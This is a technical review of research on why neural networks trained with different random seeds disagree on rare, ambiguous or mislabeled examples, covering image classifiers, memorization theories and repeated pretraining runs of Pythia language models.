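In *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, Lei, He and colleagues (2022) trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100 for 500 epochs, with 20% label noise and the same wrong labels in every run. They tracked the disagreement rate during training, which they called "algorithm decision boundary variability". It fell at first, rose while the networks were fitting the wrong labels, and then fell again. Test error followed a very similar curve. Shwartz and colleagues saw a related fall and recovery in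 how consistently networks classified the training images.

Lei and colleagues suggest that further training weakens the effect of the wrong labels on the rest of the network's predictions. In Attri and Guth's random-label networks, by contrast, disagreement on test images kept growing. One possible reason is that correct labels give the runs something to converge on after they have fitted the exceptions. But Attri and Guth stopped training within 100 epochs, so the studies do not show whether much longer training on random labels would also reduce disagreement.

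Disagreement caused by wrong labels may arise mainly in the output layer. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ten at each of many widths. They varied only the initial weights and gave every network the same labels, some of them wrong. For each test image, they found its nearest neighbor in one network's representation and checked how close that neighbor was in another network's. Their score, information imbalance, is near 0 if the neighbors match and near 1 if they are unrelated.

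In the widest networks, the imbalance between two runs' last hidden layers fell toward zero at every level of label noise. The imbalance between their output layers did so only when all the labels were correct. With wrong labels, it leveled off at a value that depended on the amount of noise. Two runs can therefore group images in nearly the same way and still give them different outputs.

This seems to conflict with Morcos and colleagues, who found that the later hidden layers of memorizing networks differed. But they used fully random labels, a different measure and images from the training set. Umar and colleagues also found that fully random labels affect hidden layers in a way that moderate label noise does not. In wide networks, moderate noise left the hidden representations almost equivalent to those learned from correct labels. But when they trained larger networks on MNIST with only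 random labels, the hidden layers became less informative than layers with random, untrained weights. A classifier for the true digits also did worse on the trained layers than on the untrained ones.

Hidden layers may also differ more when the wrong labels vary. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10, starting from the same initial weights. The more labels they randomized, the less similar the last hidden layers became. The networks in each pair had different images and different wrong labels, so the experiment didn't test the effect of the seed. The result suggests that experiments that give every run the same wrong labels leave out a source of variation that would matter if someone collected the data again.

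### Decision boundaries around mislabeled images

A network that fits an image of a watering can mislabeled "kettle" must also predict "kettle" for at least some inputs very close to it. These inputs form a region whose edge is a decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. If the region is large, it can affect predictions for other images of watering cans, and if its shape also varies between training runs, the runs will disagree about those images.

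Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, mapped these boundaries on planes through three randomly chosen images, where every point is a blend of the three. They recorded each network's prediction at 2,500 points on each plane and calculated the share of points to which two runs gave the same label, averaged over 500 planes.

When trained on correct labels, two runs of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, agreed on 83.7% of the blended images. Their test accuracy was 95.3%, so they must agree on at least 90.6% of ordinary test images. The runs therefore disagree more on blended images than on ordinary test images, although few real images look like the blended ones.

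Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, kept those labels the same in every run, and trained ResNet-18s of different widths. The unusual behavior appeared near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can only just fit its training labels. In this experiment, the threshold was at a width of about 10, compared with 64 for the standard ResNet-18.

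At the threshold, the planes broke up into many small regions with different labels, even between images with correct labels, and the pattern changed from run to run. A mislabeled image lay just inside a region with its given label. At the standard width, the boundaries were smoother and varied much less between runs, and mislabeled images lay near the middle of their regions. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) confirms the peak in fragmentation in networks trained with 10% wrong labels and finds it in the hidden layers too.

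To test whether fitting the wrong labels required the fragments, Somepalli and colleagues measured how far they could move from an image in a random direction before the prediction changed. Beyond the threshold, this distance grew with width for both mislabeled and correctly labeled images, while test error fell. Wide networks thus fitted the wrong labels without the fragments, so most of the instability at the threshold came from boundaries that were unnecessary for fitting the labels.

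Moving in a random direction adds something like television static to an image. A network may still classify a photograph of a watering can mislabeled "kettle" as a kettle under a lot of static, while classifying a photograph of another watering can correctly. This may be why the regions could grow without raising test error. The agreement scores also average over planes through all kinds of training images, so they do not show whether runs produce the same boundary around a particular mislabeled image.

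### How natural exceptions differ from random labels

Training on fully random labels differs most clearly from training on a real dataset with some wrong labels when researchers withhold an example. With fully random labels, the rest of the data gives no reason to prefer any label for the withheld image, so the runs' predictions may be spread across all ten classes. With only some wrong labels, the correctly labeled images still provide a pattern, so runs usually agree on the class that a withheld mislabeled image visibly belongs to, as in Baldock and colleagues' noise experiment.

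Atypical examples also differ from randomly labeled ones in that their features can partly support their labels. The hen-shaped kettle, for example, still has a spout and a handle. A network may therefore have to memorize only part of what makes it a kettle, and runs trained without this image may classify it correctly more often than chance. Random labels thus probably exaggerate how much runs would differ on unusual images with correct labels.

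Wrong labels in real datasets often follow a pattern too, as the Clothing1M results suggested. If an annotator consistently labels spouted watering cans as kettles, every run could make the same mistake on new images of such cans. The noise experiments of Gu and Tresp, Lei and colleagues, Umar and colleagues, and Somepalli and colleagues used artificial errors, so they do not test this case.

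## Theories of why runs share common patterns and differ on exceptions

The experiments show that accurate networks memorize exceptions and that separate runs treat the same exceptions differently. The best-known theory of memorization explains only the first finding.

### Why an accurate learner has to memorize

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treated each class as a mixture of subgroups whose members share a label. The kettle class might contain steel stovetop kettles, electric kettles and kettles shaped like animals. The learner does not know in advance how common each subgroup is. If the frequencies have a long tail, much of the data comes from subgroups so rare that the training set contains at most one example of each.

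A singleton is the only training example from its subgroup. If the other examples do not reveal its label, a learner can fit it only by memorizing it. Memorizing it is useful if the subgroup makes up about 1/*n* of the data, where *n* is the number of training examples, because other members are likely to appear later. It helps very little if the subgroup is far rarer. One example is not enough to tell these cases apart, so a learner has to memorize both kinds of singleton to get the benefit.

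Feldman's main inequality puts a price on not doing so:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons not fitted

The lowest achievable error is that of the best possible learner with the same information. The cost of each unfitted singleton is

τ₁ = E[*α*²(1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[*α*(1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻¹]

where *α* is a subgroup's frequency and E is the average over the frequencies that subgroups can have. The chance that a subgroup appears exactly once is proportional to *α*(1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subgroups that appear once. The full theorem adds similar terms for subgroups that appear more often.

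Feldman gives an example that can be worked out for 1,000 training examples. Half of the data comes from 500 common subgroups that each make up a thousandth of it, and the other half from 500,000 rare subgroups that each make up a millionth. The training set will contain about 184 singletons, meaning examples that are the only one from their subgroup, from the common subgroups and 500 from the rare ones. Fitting a common singleton improves accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and fitting a rare one by only 0.0001. The average is about 0.027 points, so a learner that mislabels all 684 singletons loses about 18 points. A learner that knew the subgroup frequencies could skip the 500 rare singletons and lose only 0.05 points.

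In a more realistic case, *n* = 50,000 examples come from 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the *k*th most common subgroup is 1/*k* as frequent as the first. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/*n* to its error. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses on the singletons gets 90% of them wrong, which raises its error about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable error of about 15%.

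Feldman extended the theorem to wrong labels by multiplying the penalty for not fitting an example by how much more probable its given label is than any other. A learner should therefore fit a lone example as long as its given label is still the best guess, even though some of these labels will be wrong. But if the dataset has plenty of other watering cans, a learner can infer from them the true label of the watering can labeled "kettle", so memorizing the wrong label brings no benefit and can do harm. Feldman suggests that networks fit such labels anyway because researchers tune training for datasets with few errors, where fitting aggressively helps.

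Some of the evidence comes from differentially private training, which prevents a network from memorizing individual labels by limiting how much any single example can affect it. Feldman cites experiments from 2017 in which private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN. Other work showed that most of the examples private networks get wrong are outliers or atypical.

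Arpit and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion in 2017, because some regularization techniques made networks worse at fitting random labels without reducing their accuracy on real data. Feldman replied that almost all of those networks still fitted their real training labels nearly perfectly. Only two techniques prevented this, and with those two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels were also less accurate on real data.

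The theory also assumes that fitting one example changes the predictions for the rest of its subgroup. Feldman proved this for some linear classifiers and argued that deep networks probably behave similarly. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* describes a later information-theoretic version of the argument and cautions that results from such settings may not carry over to more typical datasets.

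Feldman's model does not require runs to differ. The best learner in the model fits every training label and, for a subgroup it has never seen, predicts the most probable label. Two runs of this learner can disagree only where labels tie for most probable. In the Zipf case, about 17% of future inputs come from unseen subgroups, and all ten labels tie there. Two runs that make the same guesses never disagree, while two that guess independently disagree on 90% of those inputs, or 15% of all inputs. The error rate is 15% either way, so the theorem does not determine how often runs disagree.

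### The multi-view theory

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, proposed how the random seed alone could lead networks to make different errors. They wanted to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks improves accuracy even when the networks differ only in their seeds and each fits its training data perfectly.

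They start from the observation that a network can often recognize an object in several ways. A car, for instance, has wheels, windows and headlights, and any of these may be enough. Their simplest example has two classes, and training proceeds as follows:

1. Each class has two features, either of which identifies it. In 80% of images both are visible, in 10% only the first, and in 10% only the second.
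2. The random initial weights happen to match one feature of each class slightly better than the other. Training amplifies this head start, so the network learns that feature.
3. The network now classifies 90% of the training images correctly: all those with both features and half of those with only one. Once it does so confidently, these images have almost no further effect on the weights.
4. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network the second feature. It fits them through noise, meaning incidental details of each image, and reaches 100% training accuracy but only 90% test accuracy.

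Suppose the two features of a kettle are its spout and its handle. Run A learned the spout and run B the handle. The table shows how they classify 100 new photographs of kettles.

| Photographs | Run A | Run B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 with spout and handle | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 10 with only the spout | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| 10 with only the handle | Wrong | Correct | Correct |

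Each run makes 10 errors, and the two disagree on 20 photographs. If both had learned the spout, they would have made the same 10 errors and never disagreed. When runs learn each feature half the time, two runs are equally likely to learn the same feature or different ones, so the average disagreement is 10%, the same as the error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found this match between disagreement and error in real networks.

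Averaging the outputs corrects the errors because a run that recognizes a feature is much more confident than a run that does not. In the example, features of the wrong class appear at no more than a tenth of full strength. On a photograph that shows only the spout, run A therefore has strong evidence for "kettle", while run B has at most weak evidence for the other class. Ten runs almost always include at least one that learned each feature of a kettle, since the chance that all ten learned the same one is 1 in 512. A vote on labels would work less well than averaging because about half of the runs would vote for the wrong label.

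The theory also implies that runs can differ in whether they memorize the same training example. If a handle-only kettle is in the training set, run B recognizes its handle, but run A has to memorize the image. When the kettle is withheld, half of all runs get it right, so its memorization score is 0.5, the score at which runs disagree most when there are two labels.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for a large number of classes, *k*. If a share *μ* of the data shows only one of the two features, a single network fits all its training labels but has a test error between 0.49*μ* and 0.51*μ*, while an ensemble's test error is at most 0.001*μ*. If the two features are about equally strong, two runs together learn about three quarters of all features.

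The proof depends on strong assumptions. Every class has exactly two features, which do not overlap with those of other classes, and no label is wrong. The network has two layers and a specially smoothed activation function, and it trains by gradient descent in very small steps, each computed on the whole dataset.

### Testing the multi-view theory on real networks

Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten copies of a 34-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100. The copies averaged 71.7% accuracy, and their ensemble reached 76.9%. Ten networks summed and trained together as one large model reached only 68.9%, so the ensemble's gain did not come from having more weights.

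They also tested knowledge distillation, in which a new network learns to match an ensemble's output probabilities instead of the original labels. In the theory, those probabilities reveal both features of an image, so distilled networks should learn more of the features and differ less. Ten distilled networks averaged 73.6% accuracy, and combining them added 2 points, compared with 5.2 for the original ten. The distilled networks were therefore more alike but still made some different errors.

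In another test, they trained new networks on the internal outputs of an existing one and then removed seven eighths of those outputs. For one architecture, a single network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, but an ensemble's fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%. This suggests that the information needed to classify an image is available in several places. Artificial data drawn from bell-curve distributions has no such structure, and ensembles gave little or no benefit on it.

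These results show that runs pick up different useful information, but not that each class has a few distinct features and that a run misses some of them entirely. Jordan's data is hard to reconcile with the literal two-feature version. If a run that misses one spout-only kettle misses all of them, two such test images that are each correct in half of the runs should both be correct in the same half. If errors were independent, both would be correct in only a quarter of the runs. Jordan found almost no pairs of CIFAR-10 test images that departed from independence by nearly that much.

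The theory could still hold if each class has many features, each decisive for only a few images. Allen-Zhu and Li say their theorem can accommodate more features per class. With enough features, however, its predictions would be hard to distinguish from those of a theory in which a separate coin toss decides each difficult image.

### Coherent gradients

In the multi-view theory, networks learn features before they memorize noise. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, offered a more general explanation for this order. Each training step follows the sum of the individual examples' gradients. Suppose there are two equally good ways to fit each of two examples, one specific to that example and one common to both. The total gradient is then

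*g*(first example only) + 2 × *g*(shared) + *g*(second example only)

When the gradients of two examples share a direction, the training step is twice as large in that direction as in a direction that only one of them supports. With thousands of similar examples the difference is much greater, so the network mostly learns what they have in common. The network can learn an isolated example only through that example's own weak direction. Chatterjee linked this to stability, because removing one example barely changes a direction that many others support but eliminates a direction that depends on that example alone.

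*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* illustrates the idea with a linear model and four training examples. Each example has its own feature, and all four share a common feature. All weights start at zero, and the weight on the common feature grows four times as fast as the others. The model fits an example when its two weights add up to 1, so training ends with 0.8 on the common feature and 0.2 on each individual one. For an unseen fifth example with the common feature, the model outputs 0.8 of the correct value. If the examples share no feature, the model memorizes all four and outputs 0 for the fifth.

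Every run of this model is identical because all the weights start at zero. Seeds could matter if the weights instead started at small random values. The fifth example's own weight would then keep its starting value, since no training example uses it. With the common feature, the output is 0.8 of the correct value plus a small random amount, so all runs get the sign right. Without the common feature, the output is just that weight's starting value, so two runs give opposite signs half the time. Runs would therefore agree where shared directions determine the answer and differ where nothing in training determines it.

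Experiments support the claim that isolated gradient directions cause memorization. Chatterjee trained networks on MNIST with different shares of the labels shuffled. The networks learned correctly labeled digits faster than mislabeled ones. Chatterjee then limited the most extreme gradients for each weight to prevent a few examples from dominating a training step. When the limit covered at least the two highest and two lowest values in each batch of 100, training accuracy never rose above the share of correct labels.

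Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee (2020), in *Weak and Strong Gradient Directions*, scaled this test up to ImageNet. They updated each weight using the median of its gradients from the last three batches of images. A direction that only one example supports usually shows up in just one of the three batches, so the median discards it. With half the labels randomized, ordinary training fitted both correct and wrong labels, but the median method fitted only the correct ones well. When they used the average instead of the median, the memorization returned.

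In another test, which left the labels and training method unchanged, they separated ImageNet images that networks learn early from images learned late, and trained a network on each group. The network trained on easy images did better on other easy images than the network trained on hard images did on other hard ones, as one would expect if easy images have more in common with each other than hard images do. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, also found that networks tend to learn less-memorized examples earlier, and used examples' gradients during training as a less compute-intensive substitute for memorization scores.

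### Objections to the coherent-gradients account

These experiments show that networks memorize through isolated directions, but they don't show that those directions vary between runs, because they did not compare networks trained with different seeds. Stability in Chatterjee's sense is about changes in the data, so applying it to seeds requires a further step, such as the linear model's use of random starting weights.

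The relationship between gradients and memorization also changes during training. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) points out that once the network classifies the regular examples correctly, a few difficult ones strongly influence the total gradient. Chatterjee and Zielinski themselves called the link between aligned gradients and generalization "complicated". In 2020, Zielinski and colleagues described the account as only a qualitative theory. Later work added a formal measure of alignment and a bound on the gap between training and test error.

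Features learned from real patterns apparently help a network memorize exceptions too, so memorizing is not entirely case by case. Zielinski and colleagues found that a network already trained on the real ImageNet labels needed 62 epochs to learn 90% of a set of random labels, while one that started from random weights needed 81.

Gradient alignment also depends on the initial weights. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* reports that larger initial weights make the gradients of examples in the same class less aligned. In some settings, the networks then memorized the whole training set but learned almost nothing that carried over to the test set.

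Suppressing isolated directions can also stop the network from learning useful examples. The gradient of the hen-shaped kettle may be as isolated as that of the mislabeled watering can. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, notes that mislabeled examples and useful examples of rare subgroups are statistically indistinguishable during training. By Feldman's argument, a network that is kept from fitting either kind will be less accurate on the rare subgroups.

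### What an average guarantee leaves open

A newer line of theory sets limits on how much two models can differ. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, measured disagreement as the average squared difference between two models' numerical predictions. Their starting point is an exact identity:

average squared difference = 2 × (error of model 1 + error of model 2 − 2 × error of their average)

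Here error means mean squared error. If two models differ a lot, averaging them must reduce the error a lot. If each run outputs 1 on the kettle photographs it gets right and 0 on those it gets wrong, each has an error of 0.1. Their average is 0.5 on 20 of the 100 photographs, which gives an error of 0.05. The identity then gives 2 × (0.1 + 0.1 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.2, which matches the 20% of photographs on which the runs differ completely.

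For neural networks, Eaton and colleagues observed that the average of two networks with *n* units each is itself a network with 2*n* units. It therefore cannot beat the best network of that size. Let *R*ₙ be the lowest error that any network with *n* units can reach, and suppose that both models come within *ε* of it. Then

average squared difference ≤ 4(*R*ₙ − *R*₂ₙ + *ε*)

If doubling the size of two nearly optimal networks would barely reduce the error, their predictions must therefore be similar, though not necessarily accurate. For example, if the lowest error is 0.1000 at one size and 0.0975 at twice that size, the predictions of two optimal networks of the smaller size have an average squared difference of at most 0.01.

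For predictions between 0 and 1, an average squared difference of 0.01 could mean that the networks differ by 0.1 on every input. It could also mean that they agree perfectly on 99% of inputs and give opposite answers, 0 and 1, on the remaining 1%. If the tail makes up a share *t* of the inputs, the average squared difference within it can be as large as the overall average divided by *t*. Guaranteeing an average of at most 0.05 within a 1% tail would therefore require an overall average of at most 0.0005, which is 20 times smaller than 0.01.

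The identity holds for any group of inputs, including rare examples, so researchers could measure how much averaging two models helps on those examples alone. The bound is not guaranteed to hold for rare examples, because the best network overall may not be the best on them. It also does not limit disagreement between predicted labels, because outputs just above and just below 0.5 give different labels but add almost nothing to the average.

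The bound also requires networks that perform nearly as well as the best network of their size, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Eaton and colleagues assume that training includes a search over architectures.

### Predictions for the tail and for larger models

The table compares what the four approaches imply for examples withheld from training. Some entries extend the theories beyond their proven results, especially for ambiguous and mislabeled examples.

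| Approach | Rare examples | Ambiguous examples | Mislabeled examples | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tail theory | Often wrong, with or without disagreement | Outside the basic model | Runs can predict the true label if the subgroup is well represented | No prediction about disagreement |
| Multi-view theory | Disagreement if runs learned different features | Prediction depends on the features learned for both classes | Outside the theorem, but visible features should favor the true class | Disagreement persists at every width covered |
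| Coherent gradients | Disagreement where no shared direction determines the answer | Shared directions may favor both labels | Agreement on the true class, unless the wrong labels form a pattern | Possibly more shared patterns |
| Anchoring bound | No separate guarantee | Similar probabilities possible, but labels may differ | No separate guarantee | Less disagreement on average, if training is nearly optimal |

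The theories differ on why runs disagree on rare examples. In the multi-view theory, the training data contains enough information to classify a kettle by its handle alone, but some runs fail to learn it. In Feldman's model, the data may contain nothing about a new subgroup, so no learner could do better than guessing. Averaging more runs should correct the first kind of error but not the second.

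The coherent-gradients account most clearly distinguishes consistent wrong labels from isolated ones. Zielinski and colleagues conjectured that when several wrong labels are consistent, they create a shared gradient direction, and the network applies the false pattern to new images. If annotators regularly label watering cans as kettles, separate runs should therefore make the same mistake. Isolated wrong labels should have little effect on other images of the same kind.

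The theories differ most on the effect of network size. Under the scaling laws that Eaton and colleagues cite, the gap between a network's error and the minimum shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−*γ*), where *n* is the network's size and *γ* is usually between 0.05 and 0.5. The part of the bound that depends on size shrinks at the same rate. Making a network 100 times larger would reduce that part tenfold if *γ* is 0.5, but by only about a fifth if *γ* is 0.05. Chatterjee speculated that wider networks start with more directions that help many examples at once, and learn those first, but did not test the idea.

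Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, by contrast, gives nearly the same test error at every width it covers, up to *k* units per class. This is consistent with the anchoring bound. A network with two units per class could classify all of the theorem's data correctly, but gradient descent finds only one feature for most classes. The trained networks therefore perform well below the best network of their size, so *ε* remains large and the bound allows them to disagree. Making these networks larger would reduce disagreement on handle-only kettles only if the extra size helped training find the second feature.

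## Language models pretrained several times

Most of the theories assume a network that fits its whole training set. Large image classifiers often do, but language models don't. According to *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), a model with 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights) had memorized only 1.62% of its training sequences. Even after 60 passes through a set of news articles, the small models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) correctly predicted only 47.6% of the next tokens in those articles, compared with 31.1% in articles they had not seen.

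Separate pretraining runs can disagree partly because text rarely has a single correct continuation. After "She put the", a writer could choose "kettle", "pot" or "baby". Large models also usually train on most passages only once or a few times. Two runs can therefore differ on text that both trained on, as well as on text that was new to both.

Pretraining costs so much that researchers rarely repeat it. The available experiments use few seeds, small models or both.

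### Ten runs at each of five sizes

For PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues made 45 new training runs of Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. They trained nine models with new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten per size with the original runs. Every run lasted 143,000 steps and used about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of English documents.

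A new seed changes both the initial weights and how documents are packed into sequences, so a passage may be whole in one run and split across two sequences in another. That difference alone could affect which run can later reproduce the passage.

To compare the runs' answers to multiple-choice questions, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

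Agreement between seeds peaked at a *κ* of about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If a question has four options and the runs choose each equally often, a *κ* of 0.5 means that two runs give different answers 37.5% of the time. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that all the models began by choosing the same wrong default answer, so the early peak probably does not reflect shared knowledge. Later, each run's answers kept getting closer to its final answers while agreement between runs stayed flat, so the runs were settling on partly different answers.

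Of the 50 runs, only seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters had an accuracy on any task that differed from the average for their size by more than two standard deviations, counting only tasks on which the models beat chance. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training error.

The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model to find when these runs began to deviate. The model sorted each run's checkpoints into five states according to summary statistics of the weights. Stable runs passed through the states in order, whereas the outliers returned to earlier states. The outliers deviated from the usual sequence long before their test scores dropped. However, the method gave little practical warning because it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

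A training run that has gone wrong probably differs from the others on ordinary text as well as on difficult examples, so including it can make disagreement look more widespread than it is among normal runs.

### Four phases of convergence and divergence

Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size to follow how similar the runs' predictions were during training. They measured the difference between two runs, A and B, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one position in a text, this is

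KL(A, B) = Σ *p*ₐ(token) × log [*p*ₐ(token) / *p*ᵦ(token)]

where *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the probabilities that the two runs give to each possible next token. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical. Suppose run A gives "kettle" a probability of 0.8 and "pot" 0.2, while run B gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both runs would predict "kettle", but the divergence from A to B is about 0.13 bits. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this quantity over pairs of runs and positions, and called its negative "convergence", so higher values mean that the runs are more alike.

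Convergence went through four phases rather than rising steadily. The table shows them, with the amount of training text calculated from the batch size of about 2.1 million tokens.

| Phase | Training steps | Text processed by the end | Similarity between runs | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | 34 million tokens | Almost unchanged | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
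| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | 540 million tokens | Rises quickly | Match how common each token is, mostly ignoring context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | 4.2 billion tokens | Falls quickly | Begin to depend on context |
| Slow reconvergence | After 2,000 | 300 billion tokens | Rises slowly, at least in larger models | Make more use of context |

The third phase is surprising because the runs' predictions moved apart even though every model's average prediction error kept falling throughout training. This is possible because the runs all start with the same simple solution, learning, for example, that "the" is more common than "kettle". Once they begin to use context, one run may pick up a cue that another has missed, so their predictions can diverge while both improve.

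The last phase began at about the time induction heads form. These are parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads might stabilize training, but the only evidence is that the timing matches. They also warn that the early phases overlap with the warm-up period, when the learning rate is still increasing, which could affect the pattern.

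Larger models reconverged faster. Runs of the smallest models ended training about as similar to each other as they had begun. The same broad pattern appeared when the researchers tested Pythia models on choosing between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The two later phases also appeared in MultiBERTs, a set of repeated training runs of BERT, but its saved checkpoints started too late to show the first two.

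The 410-million-parameter comparison included seed 3, one of the two outliers. Seed 3 is in four of the ten pairs among the five runs. Including it probably made the largest models look less alike than normal runs of that size would, so its inclusion is unlikely to explain why they reconverged.

The flat *κ* in PolyPythias need not contradict reconvergence, because two runs' probabilities can move closer together without changing which answer either run ranks first, and the two studies measured different tasks. Fehlauer and colleagues also point out that correlations between models' predictions, which earlier studies used, can be misleading. For example, two untrained models make almost identical, nearly uniform predictions, but their tiny random deviations from uniformity are uncorrelated.

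In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to 10,000 texts from the Pile. After they excluded both outliers, fully trained 410-million-parameter Pythia runs still differed by about 0.1 bits per byte of text. Pythia models of different sizes differed by 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte. In another group of language models, storing the weights at 8-bit precision changed the predictions by a median of 0.44.

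By this measure, the seed has a modest average effect, but it adds up to about 97 bits over a text of average length (972 bytes). An average over whole texts does not show whether the difference comes from a few tokens or many.

Kishino and colleagues also tracked how much a single run's predictions changed late in training. For the 410-million-parameter model, the divergence from an earlier checkpoint grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.15, so ten times as many steps increased it by only about 40%. The weights kept drifting much faster. Each run's predictions had nearly settled, so a little more training would probably not have removed the differences between seeds.

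### Rare tokens and memorized passages

The average also hides how much more runs differ on rare tokens than on common ones. Fehlauer and colleagues grouped tokens by frequency and found that, during the sharp-divergence phase, runs stayed fairly similar on frequent tokens but diverged widely on infrequent ones. At the end of training, runs were less alike on infrequent tokens than at initialization.

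The comparison with untrained models makes the trained runs look worse than they are. Untrained models agree because they have learned nothing yet and give every token nearly the same probability. Training reduced prediction error on rare tokens too, so the trained runs had learned something about them, though not the same thing.

Runs also converged more on function words, such as "the" and "of", than on nouns, adjectives and verbs. Since function words tend to be common, the researchers fitted a regression that included both frequency and part of speech, and it supported the findings for each.

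Runs agreed strongly on tokens that the trained models predicted with near certainty. Above about 1 bit of surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token), convergence was roughly the same for harder and easier tokens. A token can therefore be very hard to predict without causing unusually large differences between runs, just as every run can misclassify an image in the same way.

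In the study, the tokens with the least divergence included "ptions" and "'t", which mostly complete a word that has already begun. The tokens with the most divergence included "LEY", "OR" and "äll", which are fragments in capital letters or with an unusual character. Many continuations may be plausible where these fragments occur.

The evidence comes from only 4,662 tokens of English validation text, so some of the frequency groups may be small. The outlier may also have exaggerated the divergence on rare tokens at the largest size. *From Parallels to Divergence* (October 2026), a study of grammar, offers limited support for the idea that runs differ most where models are weak. It compares three seeds in 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and model configuration. The median gap between the highest and lowest learning scores was only 0.020, but the average gaps were 0.177 and 0.141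 for two phenomena with accuracies near 75%, where chance was 50%. However, scores near perfect accuracy have less room to vary, and these are gaps in overall scores, not disagreements on particular sentences.

These results do not show that runs disagree most on memorized text. A model may memorize a license made up almost entirely of common words, and a sentence it has never seen may contain a rare word. Fehlauer and colleagues also used validation text, so their result concerns predictions for new passages.

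Passages that models can recite tend to be frequent in the training data. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 94% of the sequences memorized by a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) also finds that more frequent sequences are more likely to be memorized, and that half-memorized sequences are intermediate in frequency. The rare tokens on which runs diverge may therefore have little in common with the repeated passages that they recite.

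### Five runs tested on the same removed passages

The most direct comparison of recalled text comes from *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. The experiment with a model of 1.6 billion parameters had four steps:

1. Pretrain a base model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text.
2. Give it the first 25 tokens of every training document and record the cases in which it reproduces the next 25 exactly. There were 151,598 such sequences.
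3. Remove these sequences from the training data.
4. Pretrain new models from scratch on the remaining text and test whether they still complete the sequences.

The researchers trained five models with each of three filters. The exact filter removed a 50-token stretch of text only if it matched a target in full. A stricter filter removed any 50-token stretch that shared 20 consecutive tokens with a target, and the strictest removed any that shared 10.

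| Filter | Average completed per run | Completed by both runs 1 and 2 | Share of run 1's completions repeated by run 2 | Completed by all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 62,271 | 49,606 | 82% | 34,185 |
| 20 tokens | 12,029 | 8,916 | 74% | 5,897 |
| 10 tokens | 4,073 | 3,330 | 85% | 2,666 |

Under the exact filter, the five runs completed similar numbers of sequences, between 60,035 and 66,077 each. But only 34,185 sequences were common to all five, or 55% of the average run's total. Image classifiers also have similar overall scores across runs but differ on individual examples.

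The overlap is still far greater than chance. Runs 1 and 2 differed on 24,827 sequences (16% of all the targets), which one run completed and the other did not. If every sequence had been equally easy to complete and the runs had been independent, runs 1 and 2 would have differed on about 48%, and all five runs would have shared fewer than 1,800 completions. Most of what a run recalls therefore depends on the data, though a substantial minority depends on the run.

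Under the exact filter, the number of sequences common to every run fell from 49,606 with two runs to 42,512 with three, 37,654 with four and 34,185 with five. The researchers describe the shared completions as starting to converge on a "core set", but the fifth run still removed 9% of the remaining sequences, so more runs would probably shrink the set further.

The totals also show that completions of separate sequences were not independent, whereas the errors of Jordan's image classifiers on separate test images nearly were. Given the overlap between runs 1 and 2, independent completions would make the total vary between runs with a standard deviation of only about 110 sequences. The actual standard deviation was 2,191, about 20 times as large, so some sequences must tend to be completed or missed together.

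Shared templates are a likely reason, because many of the completed sequences came from pages that repeat the same wording with a different name, such as genealogy pages about surnames and citations for study guides. A run that learns one template slightly better could complete hundreds of these sequences that another run just misses. The runs may also differ a little in overall quality.

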